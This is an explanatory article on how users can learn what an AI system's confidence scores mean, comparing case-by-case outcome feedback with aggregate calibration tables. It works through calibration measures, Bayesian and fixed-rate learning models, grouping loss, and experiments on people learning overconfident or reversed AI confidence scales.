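# Trial-by-trial versus aggregate feedback about AI confidence

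## What are trial-by-trial and aggregate feedback about AI confidence?

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer, such as 90% for one diagnosis and 60% for the next. Trial-by-trial and aggregate feedback are two ways for users to learn how reliable these scores are. A trial is one case in which the AI gives an answer with a score and the user decides what to do with it. With trial-by-trial feedback, the user finds out whether the AI was right in each case, usually immediately after the decision. Aggregate feedback is a periodic summary of how often the AI was right over many cases. The most detailed summaries give a separate figure for each confidence level.

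In the experiment in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), participants watched coloured dots move for one second, saw the AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots together with a confidence score, judged whether the AI was right, and learned immediately whether their judgment was correct. They were not told how accurate the AI was. Users outside the laboratory often don't know this either, and taking the scores at face value is risky. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right. The gap also varied with difficulty, so a user cannot correct the scores by subtracting nine points from each. On easy science questions most models were underconfident, while on the hardest version of a task about predicting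 a person's age at death, their stated confidence averaged 34.2% when the true chance was 9.6%.

### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, gives the usual formal definition of calibration: a judge is calibrated if, in the long run, the proportion of true statements among all those given a certain probability equals that probability. A judge who says 80% and is right 70% of the time is overconfident, and one who says 80% and is right 95% of the time is underconfident. Calibration is a property of a set of cases, so Lichtenstein and colleagues point out that one false statement at 70% confidence does not discredit the judge, whereas 10,000 statements at 70% with only 25 of them true certainly would. Much of the user's difficulty in judging an AI's calibration comes from seeing the cases one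 at a time.

Discrimination, which some researchers call resolution, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) illustrates how it differs from calibration with the example of a doctor who gives every newborn a 50% chance of being a boy. The doctor is perfectly calibrated, but the predictions don't separate boys from girls.

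An AI can be in the doctor's position. Suppose it answers 200 questions, gets 100 right, and says 50% every time. Its calibration table, which lists the number of cases and the share right at each confidence level, has a single row:

| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% |

Another AI also gets 100 of the 200 right but is overconfident throughout:

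| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 60% | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The running example is the AI in the 90% row, which is right 70% of the time when it says 90%. Both of this AI's confidence numbers are too high, but unlike a constant 50%, they help show which answers are more likely to be right. A user who has learned that "90%" means about 70% and "60%" means about 30% can rely on the 90% answers and check the others. Recalibration is translating the AI's stated confidence into one's own estimate of the chance that it is right. Its purpose is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

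Real systems can resemble the overconfident AI. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, state a probability for each, and then try to settle them. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, its stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%).

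| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

These numbers are far too high to use as probabilities, but they have some value as a ranking. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. However, there were only nine successes, and several of those problems were solved by related proofs, so the evidence for the ranking is much weaker than the evidence for the overconfidence.

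### Two ways to score a set of answers

Researchers often reduce such a table to a single number. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, over N cases:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

A perfect Brier score is 0. If an AI gives ten answers at 90% confidence and seven are right, its score is (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.25, the same as if it had reported 50% confidence each time. If it had reported 70% each time, its score would have been 0.21.

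Expected calibration error, or ECE, starts by sorting the cases into bins by confidence. Each bin has n cases, a mean stated confidence s and a share right r, and the error is the average gap weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |s − r|

For the overconfident AI with two confidence levels, this is 0.5 × |0.9 − 0.7| + 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.3| = 0.25. The AI that always says 50% gets zero, the best possible value. It also has the better Brier score (0.25 versus 0.275, where lower is better), even though its constant confidence doesn't help the user tell which answers are more likely to be right.

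A decomposition by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, described by Lichtenstein and colleagues, explains the odd result. The Brier score equals the uncertainty in the outcomes, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for discrimination. For the overconfident AI, that is 0.25 + 0.065 − 0.04 = 0.275. A user who recalibrates perfectly removes the 0.065 penalty and keeps the credit, so the score falls to 0.21. Recalibration can't improve the 0.25 score of the AI that always says 50%.

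ECE is the standard measure in machine learning. A measure of the same form, by the psychologists Adams and Adams, dates from 1961, and *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) applied the current version to neural networks. ECE depends on the choice of bins, and because it uses absolute differences, it doesn't show whether the AI was over- or underconfident. A low ECE also doesn't imply accuracy. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "cat" with 70% confidence for each of ten pictures, seven of which show cats. Its ECE is zero. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a less extreme mismatch between accuracy and ECE among 15 language models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6, at 76.0%, had a lower ECE (0.069 against 0.086). A human volunteer with internet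 access and a minute per question had a lower ECE than both, at 0.053, but got only 70.5% of the answers right.

### What misleading confidence costs

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, measured how people's decisions change when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match whether it is right. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Each person first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change the answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. On the eight puzzles where the label matched the advice (right with high confidence, or wrong with low), accuracy rose by 20 percentage points from the first answer to the final one. On the seven where it did not match, accuracy rose by 2 points, which is hard to distinguish from no change. People whose first answer was wrong mostly accepted correct advice labelled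 high confidence and mostly refused correct advice labelled low confidence. The study's index of these refusals, where a value above 1 means people refused more often than they accepted, was 0.54 when the label matched the advice and 6.29 when it did not.

Puzzle difficulty may account for part of the difference, because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, with different puzzles in each condition. Fregosi and colleagues also define "calibrated" case by case, which is closer to discrimination than to long-run calibration. Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label pointed in the right direction on eight, so even perfect feedback could hardly have helped participants interpret it. Feedback is more likely to help when an AI is overconfident in a regular way, because users can learn a stable pattern.

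### Ten cases, seen two ways

Take ten cases in which the running example's AI says 90%. Under trial-by-trial feedback the user makes a decision, sees one word, and moves on to the next case. The ten words might be: right, right, wrong, right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, right. Under aggregate feedback the user sees none of this as it happens and later gets one row of a calibration table:

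| Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% |

The single outcomes contain all the information in the row, provided that the user remembers the score that went with each one. In practice the 90% cases are mixed with cases at 60% and 80%, so the user has to keep a separate mental tally for each level. The row provides the count but omits other details. A user who sees only "7 of 10" can't tell that two of the three errors came in the last four cases, or whether all three involved the same sort of question. *Feedback-labelling synergies in judgmental stock price forecasting* (Goodwin, Önkal-Atay and colleagues, 2003) describes the trade-off for forecasters: averaging filters out noise and draws attention away from the latest result, but an average lags behind when circumstances change and takes several periods to become meaningful. Ten cases are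 too few to settle whether an AI is overconfident, in either form.

### Grain, timing and content

Trial-by-trial and aggregate feedback often differ in three ways at once: grain (whether the feedback covers one case or many), timing (whether it arrives immediately or later), and content (whether it gives only what happened or also compares that with the stated confidence). Typical trial-by-trial feedback gives a single outcome immediately, without the comparison. A typical calibration table pools many cases, arrives late, and shows the share of cases the AI got right next to its stated confidence.

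These features can vary separately. In *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices* (Onkal and Muradoglu, 1995), students forecast the weekly price changes of 34 stocks on the Istanbul exchange over four weeks. At each new session, one group got the previous Friday's closing prices, so they learned individual outcomes, but late and in a batch. Another group also saw the actual price changes marked beside the probabilities they had written down the week before, which added content without changing the grain or timing. A performance feedback group received all of that plus accuracy scores and a comparison of their average forecasts with the proportions that came true.

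If an experiment changes two of these features together, its results can't show which one mattered. Suppose half the users of an AI see "right" or "wrong" after every case, while the other half get a calibration table on Friday. If the second group ends up interpreting the confidence scores better, the cause could be the pooling of cases, the delay before looking back, or seeing 70% printed next to 90%. To test grain alone, an experimenter would have to give both groups the same outcomes and confidence scores at the same time, as a list for one group and a table for the other.

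Practical constraints make it hard to compare the two kinds of feedback cleanly. Goodwin and colleagues gave outcomes to all their forecasters, including those who received calibration summaries. Without the latest prices, people would have had to forecast further and further ahead, and the experiment could not have separated the effect of missing outcomes from the effect of a longer horizon. The choice was sensible, but it means that the experiment compares outcomes with outcomes plus a summary, and leaves open how well a summary works alone.

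### The forecasting researchers' terms

Most experiments that compare outcome feedback with summary feedback come from research on probability forecasting, which uses its own terms. Onkal and Muradoglu define outcome feedback as information about how a previously predicted event turned out. Performance feedback is information about the accuracy of the forecaster's predictions, calculated from the predictions and outcomes. It can cover aspects of accuracy other than calibration. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal tested separate versions for calibration and resolution, which they gave between sessions of 55 forecasts.

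Environmental feedback is information about the thing to be predicted. Stone and Opel give the example of telling a doctor that a high fever goes with pneumonia, which is information about pneumonia, not about the doctor's record. They warn that other researchers use the term somewhat differently. Goodwin and colleagues, for instance, use "task properties feedback" to mean statistical information about a forecasting task, such as trends and correlations.

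In these terms, trial-by-trial feedback about an AI is outcome feedback given one case at a time, usually immediately, while aggregate feedback is performance feedback on the AI's judgments. The comparison is imperfect because the forecasters were learning about their own confidence. A forecaster who learns that their "90%" predictions come true 70% of the time can start saying 70%, but an AI's user can only change how they interpret the number it displays. The user also has no inside knowledge of how the AI produced that number.

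No experiment appears to have randomly assigned AI users to see either single outcomes or summaries of the same outcomes. Studies of AI users show directly what people learn from each kind of feedback separately, but the evidence comparing the two comes largely from studies of forecasters and applies to AI users by analogy.

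## What could an ideal learner take from each kind of feedback?

We can compare the two kinds of feedback without an experiment by asking what a learner with perfect memory and flawless arithmetic would get from each. If that learner would be equally well informed either way, any advantage people get from one kind must come from human limits or from real conditions that break the assumptions.

### Why the counts are enough

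Suppose that each answer the AI gives at 90% confidence has the same fixed chance θ of being right, independently of the others, and that nothing else about the case matters. For the running example's series of ten outcomes, the probability is

θ × θ × (1 − θ) × θ × θ × θ × (1 − θ) × θ × (1 − θ) × θ = θ⁷(1 − θ)³

Any other order of seven right and three wrong gives the same expression. A learner who sees only "7 of 10" has to allow for all 120 possible orders, so the probability of that result is 120 × θ⁷(1 − θ)³. The 120 cancels when the learner compares one value of θ with another, so the full series and the count alone both favour θ = 0.7 over θ = 0.9 by (0.7/0.9)⁷ × (0.3/0.1)³, or about 4.6 to 1.

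Statisticians call such counts sufficient statistics, because they contain all the information in the data about the unknown quantity. With several confidence levels, the learner needs two counts per level. The overconfident AI has two levels, so four counts can replace a list of 200 scores and outcomes.

An ideal learner can use a summary to recalibrate the overconfident AI's scores only if the summary is broken down by confidence level. The overall result, "100 of 200 right", is the same for the overconfident AI and the AI that always says 50%, so even an ideal learner couldn't recalibrate the overconfident AI's scores from that figure alone.

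### The Beta-Bernoulli update

The standard way to turn these counts into a belief is the Beta-Bernoulli update. The learner's belief about θ takes the form of a Beta distribution with two parameters, a and b, which work like counts of imaginary earlier cases: a right and b wrong. The mean of the distribution, a/(a + b), is the learner's estimate of the chance that the next answer is right. Each right answer adds 1 to a, and each wrong answer adds 1 to b. After k right answers in n cases,

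Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with mean (a + k)/(a + b + n)

Take a user who starts out believing the AI's 90%, but only as firmly as ten cases would justify. That belief is Beta(9, 1), and the ten outcomes change it as follows:

| Case | Outcome | Belief | Estimated chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | Beta(9, 1) | 90.0% |
| 1 | Right | Beta(10, 1) | 90.9% |
| 2 | Right | Beta(11, 1) | 91.7% |
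| 3 | Wrong | Beta(11, 2) | 84.6% |
| 4 | Right | Beta(12, 2) | 85.7% |
| 5 | Right | Beta(13, 2) | 86.7% |
| 6 | Right | Beta(14, 2) | 87.5% |
| 7 | Wrong | Beta(14, 3) | 82.4% |
| 8 | Right | Beta(15, 3) | 83.3% |
| 9 | Wrong | Beta(15, 4) | 78.9% |
| 10 | Right | Beta(16, 4) | 80.0% |

A user with the same starting belief who sees one row of a calibration table, "7 of 10", goes from Beta(9, 1) to Beta(16, 4) in a single step. *Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, a chapter of the statistics textbook Bayes Rules!, gives a similar example from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 26 of 40 people gave what they thought was a severe electric shock. The chapter splits the 40 people over three imaginary days, and a psychologist who starts at Beta(1, 10) ends at Beta(27, 24) whether the days come in order, in reverse, or all at once. The chapter also proves that, for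 independent data, the final belief doesn't depend on the order or grouping.

The final estimate of 80% is halfway between the initial 90% and the observed 70% because the starting belief and the data each have the weight of ten cases. After 100 cases with 70 right, the starting belief would have only 1/11 of the weight, and the estimate would be 71.8%. More data can't always correct a bad starting belief. Bayes Rules! gives the example of a researcher who is certain that a proportion is no higher than 25%, and who therefore stays below 25% even after seeing 8 out of 10. A user who is certain that "90%" never means less than 85% will likewise not go below 85% under either kind of feedback.

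The two users end with the same belief but differ along the way. After the seventh case, the user with trial-by-trial feedback is down to 82%, while the one waiting for the table is still at 90% and may be making worse decisions. For an ideal learner, immediate outcomes are therefore at least as good as a later summary, and better if any decisions in the meantime depend on them. This advantage comes from timing rather than level of detail, since a table updated after every case would have it too.

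### How many cases it takes

If the AI is right with probability p, the share of n cases it gets right has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is the typical distance between the observed share and p. For p = 0.7, the standard error is about 15 percentage points after 10 cases, 6.5 after 50 and 4.6 after 100.

With only ten cases, results can easily be misleading by chance. An AI that is right 90% of the time will get seven or fewer right in about 7% of sets of ten. About 15% of users would see the running example's AI get nine or ten right, so their table row would make it look well calibrated or even underconfident.

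How many cases would be enough? Suppose the learner is choosing between two hypotheses, "right 70% of the time" and "right 90% of the time", and starts with even odds. Each right answer multiplies the odds in favour of 70% by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.3/0.1 = 3, so one error outweighs four correct answers. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If the true figure is 70%, the average gain per case is

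0.7 × ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 0.154

This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20 ≈ 3.00, and 3.00/0.154 is about 19.5, so the learner needs on average about 20 cases at the 90% level. If one case in five carries that score, the learner needs about 100 cases in all.

Some users will need more than 20 cases and others fewer. Fourteen right out of 20 gives odds of about 22 to 1, but nearly a quarter of users of this AI would see at least 16 right, which leaves the odds below 1.5 to 1. Starting beliefs also matter: a user who initially favours 90% by 5 to 1 needs about 30 cases. The size of the error matters much more. If "90%" really means 85%, the average gain falls to 0.012 per case, and reaching 20 to 1 takes about 245 cases at that level, or more than 1,200 in all. All these figures assume that every outcome was recorded correctly.

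Learning what the scores mean also doesn't guarantee good judgments. A user who knows the two-level AI perfectly, accepting its 90% answers and rejecting its 60% answers, will judge its correctness accurately 70% of the time. In Li and Steyvers's dot experiment, the confidence scores separated right from wrong answers well enough for an ideal observer to reach 97% accuracy.

### A learner with a fixed learning rate

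A simpler learner keeps no counts, only a running estimate, and moves it part of the way towards each new outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and α is the learning rate. At α = 0.2, a user who starts at 90% goes up to 92% after a right answer, or down to 72% after a wrong one.

The Beta-Bernoulli update can be written in the same form, but its learning rate shrinks as the user accumulates evidence. For the user who starts at Beta(9, 1), the rate is 1/11 on the first case, 1/20 on the tenth and 1/110 on the hundredth. With a fixed rate of 0.2, the latest outcome gets a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16 and the one before that 0.128, however many cases the user has seen.

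The fixed-rate learner's estimate therefore depends on the order of the outcomes. In the running example, it starts at 90% and ends at 68% after ten cases. With the same outcomes in reverse order, it would end at 78%. It would end at 89% if the three errors came first and 50% if they came last. The ideal learner's estimate would be 80% in any order.

It also limits precision. Let σ² be the variance of a single outcome and V the variance of the running estimate once the starting value has faded. Each new estimate is (1 − α) times the old one plus α times an independent outcome, so

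V = (1 − α)²V + α²σ², which gives V = σ² × α/(2 − α)

At α = 0.2, V is σ²/9, the same as for a plain average of nine cases. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* derives the same formula for monitoring factory processes, where engineers use this kind of running estimate. In SAS's statistics software manual, *EWMACHART Statement* gives the equivalent rule that a fixed weight r matches a plain average over w cases when r = 2/(w + 1).

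For an AI that is right 70% of the time, the fixed-rate estimate fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 15 points, whether the learner has seen 50 cases or 1,000. A calibration table covering 100 cases has a standard error of 4.6 points. If people learn in roughly this way, a summary could help them a lot even though it adds no information. Lowering the learning rate from α = 0.2 to 0.05 would also help, reducing the standard deviation to about 7 points, but the starting belief would then take about 45 cases to lose 90% of its weight, instead of about 10.

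A fixed learning rate can be reasonable because AI systems change. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of its first 100 cases at some confidence level, and then an update cuts its reliability to 60%. Ten cases later, a plain average of all 110 would still be about 87%, while an estimate with a learning rate of 0.2 would have fallen from 90% to about 63% on average. A learner should weight all cases equally if they are sure that reliability is stable, but give recent cases more weight if they expect it to change. Weighting recent cases more requires knowing which ones are recent.

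### What a summary leaves out

A calibration table covering a long period omits the order of the results. If an AI gets 45 of its first 50 answers right and 25 of the next 50, the row is "70 of 100", but the best guess about its current reliability is closer to 50%. Order can also reveal that the cases aren't independent. If the 100 cases came as 20 groups of five near-identical questions, and the AI got each group either all right or all wrong, they would provide only as much evidence as 20 cases. The standard error would be about 10 points instead of 4.6, and a user couldn't tell this from the row.

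The table also omits what the cases were about. Suppose the 100 answers at 90% confidence break down like this:

| Answers scored 90% | Cases | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 50 | 48 | 96% |
| Unusual questions | 50 | 22 | 44% |
| All | 100 | 70 | 70% |

A user who sees only the bottom row would conclude that the AI is overconfident. If they accept any answer that is more likely right than wrong, they would accept every "90%" answer. But the AI is underconfident on routine questions and usually wrong on the unusual ones. A user who accepts all 100 answers judges 70 correctly, while one who accepts the routine answers and rejects the others judges 76 correctly.

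Recalibration can't fix this. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a language model that is underconfident about US state capitals and overconfident about citations to academic papers. Its scores could still be perfectly calibrated when pooled across both topics. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives a medical example, in which a calibrated classifier assigns a group of people a 60% risk of cancer. The group could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do.

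Grouping loss is the added error from ignoring such differences. Under the Brier score, the grouping loss at a given confidence level is the variance of the true chances among the cases at that level. In the routine and unusual questions above, those chances are 0.26 above and below the average of 0.70, so the grouping loss is 0.26² ≈ 0.068. Overconfidence adds (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, and unavoidable uncertainty adds the remaining 0.142, which brings the row's Brier score to 0.25. The pooled row therefore shows the overconfidence but not the grouping loss, which is larger.

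There is good evidence that this happens in real systems. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in existing neural networks for images and text, especially on data unlike their training data. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, looked for it in 12 language models on four benchmarks. Their method learns which inputs have similar calibration errors, then averages the gap between confidence and outcome among neighbouring inputs. Many combinations of model and benchmark had distinct regions of over- and underconfidence, though others were miscalibrated in much the same way throughout. A pooled table would therefore lose a lot of information about some AIs but little about others.

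They first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. The confidence scores were accurate in one cluster of cases, too high in a second and too low in a third. For cases with a score of 70%, the shifts they used imply true chances of about 70%, 46% and 86%, respectively. The scores looked nearly calibrated when all the cases were graphed together. The method still recovered the errors in each cluster closely, with a correlation of 0.95 between estimated and true errors.

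A summary broken down by type of question would restore some of the detail that pooling removes, but its designer has to choose the types. If answers given 70% confidence fall into one group where 60% are right and another where 80% are, separating the groups shows that difference but not any differences within each group. The relevant types may not be obvious from the wording of the questions. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), every question followed the template "Name one X that satisfies Y", but the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B ranged from nearly perfect on languages and rivers to much lower on regions and awards. The easy topics would have dominated a pooled result, so the study calculated its measures for each topic before averaging them.

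Users who see single cases can notice patterns that nobody thought to put in a table. An ideal learner who already suspected the exact split between routine and unusual questions would need only about 16 cases where the AI stated 90% confidence to favour that split by 20 to 1 over a uniform accuracy of 70%. But the cases can be divided in many ways, and finer divisions leave fewer cases in each group. Dividing 100 cases into ten types leaves about ten of each, which brings the standard error for each type back up to about 15 points.

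Some summaries also merge neighbouring confidence scores into bands. Suppose a band from 80% to 100% contains 50 answers scored 82%, of which 30 were right, and 50 scored 98%, of which 40 were right. Its row will show an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 70%, the same as in the running example, and the user won't learn that the 98% answers are more reliable. *Calibrate* (2022) points out that over- and underconfident predictions within a band can even cancel out completely, so that the band shows no error.

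### When users have their own view of each case

Even a detailed calibration table for the AI leaves out the user's own opinion. A doctor who is already fairly sure of a diagnosis should respond differently to an AI's "70%" than one who has no idea. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) analyses how quickly a decision-maker can learn to combine their own opinion with the AI's confidence. Earlier theory, such as *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025), considered how an algorithm should choose what to show a person who learns from experience.

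In their model, the decision-maker first forms a level of confidence that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, then sees the AI's confidence in the same answer, makes a decision and finds out the truth. Their measure of learning is regret: the total benefit lost, over T cases, compared with someone who knew the best decision for every combination of the two confidence levels from the start. With H levels of human confidence and B levels of AI confidence, they prove that for any way of learning there are situations in which the expected regret is at least proportional to

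√(H × B × T)

The average regret per case is this divided by T, so it falls only in proportion to 1/√T. With ten times as many AI confidence levels, the learner needs ten times as many cases to bring the bound on average regret down to the same value, because each combination of human and AI confidence may have to be learned separately. Four human levels and ten AI levels make 40 combinations, so 1,000 cases provide an average of 25 for each.

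Learning can be much faster if the two kinds of confidence are aligned, meaning that the chance of "yes" never falls when the human's confidence, the AI's confidence or both go up. The best policy then sets a threshold for each level of human confidence and decides "yes" whenever the AI's confidence is above it. Every outcome at a given level of human confidence helps locate that level's threshold, whatever the AI's confidence was. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an algorithm whose expected regret is at most a constant times √(H × T × log T). This bound does not depend on the number of AI confidence levels, and when there are few enough human levels relative to T, it does not depend on the number of those either.

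To see whether this holds when alignment is imperfect, they ran learning algorithms on data from two earlier experiments. In one, 703 people predicted the outcome of a card game. In the other, 471 people judged the period of paintings, whether texts were sarcastic, which US city was in a picture, and whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In all four groups of the card game and three of the four other tasks, algorithms that looked for a threshold or a steadily rising pattern had less regret than one that kept a separate tally for each combination. The exception was the income task, where the chance of "yes" didn't rise steadily with the AI's confidence. Because the learners were algorithms, the results show what can be learned from the data but don't measure how fast people learn.

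The tallies in this model are again counts of outcomes, so a table could in principle supply them. It would need a row for each combination of human and AI confidence, whereas an ordinary calibration table has rows only for the AI's confidence. A user who sees single outcomes can remember how sure they were each time. To include this in a summary, a provider would have to ask users for their confidence before showing them the AI's.

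The model also assumes that the AI doesn't change and that the user learns the true outcome whatever they decide. But a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Corvelo Benz and colleagues note that their lower bound extends to such cases, but leave open how much alignment would help in them.

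## How do people learn what AI confidence means from single outcomes?

People can learn what an AI's confidence scores mean from single outcomes, at least when they see the outcomes immediately and the scores separate right answers from wrong ones well. The most direct evidence comes from the dot experiment by Li and Steyvers. They also used the participants' choices to model how each outcome changes the way a person reads the next score.

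### Fifty cases with immediate feedback

Each of the 200 participants judged 50 of the AI's answers and earned one cent for every correct judgment. The two colours in fact always had the same number of dots, so participants could do well only by working out how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half the time, so participants who accepted or rejected every answer would score about 50%.

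Li and Steyvers randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the AI, which differed in the confidence attached to right and wrong answers:

| Version | Median confidence when right | Median confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first ten cases | Participants' accuracy, last ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
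| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants improved with all four versions of the AI, and not just by becoming more suspicious of it. With the overconfident version, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten cases but 19% in the last ten, when they also accepted 92% of its right answers. The study had no group without feedback, but the dots themselves contained no information, so participants probably learned from the feedback.

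### How one outcome changes the reading of every score

The model works in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and their natural logarithm is 0 at 50%, about 2.20 at 90% and about −2.20 at 10%. If the AI states confidence c, the model assumes that the participant's own estimate v of the chance that it is right follows a straight line in log-odds:

ln(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c/(1 − c))

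The intercept b is baseline trust, and raising it raises the estimate at every level of confidence. The slope w is sensitivity to confidence. A person with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the scores at face value. A person with w = 0 ignores them, and a person with a negative w trusts the AI less when its confidence is higher.

After each case, the participant compares the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) with the estimate. The difference is the prediction error, δ = outcome − v, and it changes both numbers:

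new b = b + α_b × δ

new w = w + α_w × δ × ln(c/(1 − c))

This is the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists developed to explain conditioning. It resembles the fixed-rate learner's rule, except that one error adjusts two quantities, each with its own learning rate. The change in the slope also depends on the score, so an outcome at 50% confidence, where the log-odds are zero, does not change the slope.

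By the model's estimate, the average participant started with b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. This person would read "50%" as about 65%. For "90%", the log-odds are 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, which is about 89%, so the initial reading is close to face value. Now suppose that the AI says 90% and is wrong. The prediction error is −0.89. In the overconfident condition, the learning rates after a wrong answer were 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity, which gives

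new b = 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.89 = 0.19

new w = 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.20 = 0.59

The next time the AI reports 90% confidence, the log-odds are 0.19 + 0.59 × 2.20 = 1.49, so the participant interprets that as about 82%. An ideal learner with the starting belief Beta(9, 1) would also drop to 82% after one error, but the learning rates in this model don't shrink with experience as the ideal learner's do.

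The error also changes how the participant interprets scores not on the screen. Their reading of "60%" falls from 71% to 61%, even though the AI has not given a score of 60%. This helps explain how people could learn so much from 50 cases spread over 11 possible scores, since a learner who kept a separate tally for each score would have had fewer than five cases in each on average. The shortcut would work less well with an AI whose scores were accurate up to 80% and far too high above it, because a single straight line can't describe that pattern.

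### Unequal learning rates

Baseline trust and sensitivity changed at different rates after right and wrong answers. With the overconfident AI, baseline trust moved faster after wrong answers (0.46, against 0.29 after right ones), while sensitivity moved faster after right answers (0.55, against 0.05 after wrong ones). With the underconfident AI, the pattern reversed. Baseline trust moved faster after right answers (0.51, against 0.14), and sensitivity moved faster after wrong ones (0.49, against 0.04). The rates were more even in the other two conditions. Li and Steyvers conclude that people learn most from the outcomes that best reveal an AI's bias, such as a confident mistake by an overconfident AI.

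Participants can't have learned much from confident mistakes. In the distributions that generated the overconfident AI's scores, only about one wrong answer in 70 would appear on screen as 80% or higher, so most participants would never have seen one. Wrong answers clustered around 50%, where they lower baseline trust but barely affect the slope, while right answers clustered around 90%, where they make the slope steeper. The unequal rates may therefore partly reflect where the outcomes fell on the confidence scale.

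Over the 50 cases, baseline trust in this condition fell from 0.62 to −1.9, and sensitivity rose to about 2.8. The table turns the average parameters into readings and compares them with the accuracy implied by the distributions that generated the scores:

| Stated confidence | Reading at the start | Reading after 50 cases | AI's actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71% | 32% | 1% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 26% |
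| 80% | 83% | 88% | 95% |
| 90% | 89% | 99% | over 99% |

All four readings moved in the right direction, but the learned curve was still much too flat. Li and Steyvers nevertheless describe the learned curves as closely tracking the AI's. The "overconfident" AI was overconfident overall, with stated confidence averaging about 69% and accuracy of 50%, but the table shows that its 80% and 90% answers were right more often than it stated. Participants were therefore correct to learn to trust "90%" more, whereas a user of the running example's AI, whose 90% answers are right 70% of the time, has to learn to trust "90%" less.

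The learning rates from this condition would not get that user there. Suppose an AI says 90% every time and is right 70% of the time. With these rates, a right answer raises the log-odds by 2.95 × (1 − v), and a wrong one lowers them by 0.70 × v. In the long run the two balance when

0.7 × 2.95 × (1 − v) = 0.3 × 0.70 × v

which gives an average v of about 91%. The user would go on believing the 90% indefinitely. With equal rates for right and wrong answers, the average would settle at 70%. So either people's learning rates adapt to the AI they are using, or some users will settle on the wrong reading however many outcomes they see. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because each participant used only one AI.

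### Who learned the reversed scale

The AI's reversed confidence scale was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if their accuracy over the last 20 cases was 60% or lower. By that standard, 44% failed to learn the reversed scale, compared with less than 15% in each of the other conditions.

Learners and non-learners both began by treating high confidence as a good sign. By the end, the learners treated it as a bad sign, with an average slope of −2.15. The non-learners' average slope was 0.01, so they no longer treated high confidence as either a good or a bad sign.

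In the model, the two groups differed in how fast they changed their sensitivity to confidence. The learners' rates were 0.14 after right answers and 0.50 after wrong ones, compared with 0.04 and 0.015 for the non-learners. The two groups had similar rates for baseline trust, so the non-learners were still adjusting their general opinion of the AI. These rates show where the groups differed but don't explain why, because they come from the same choices that were used to sort people into the groups. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) makes a related distinction, for the beliefs people report about an AI, between whether a belief changes and how much it changes.

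### An unusually easy signal

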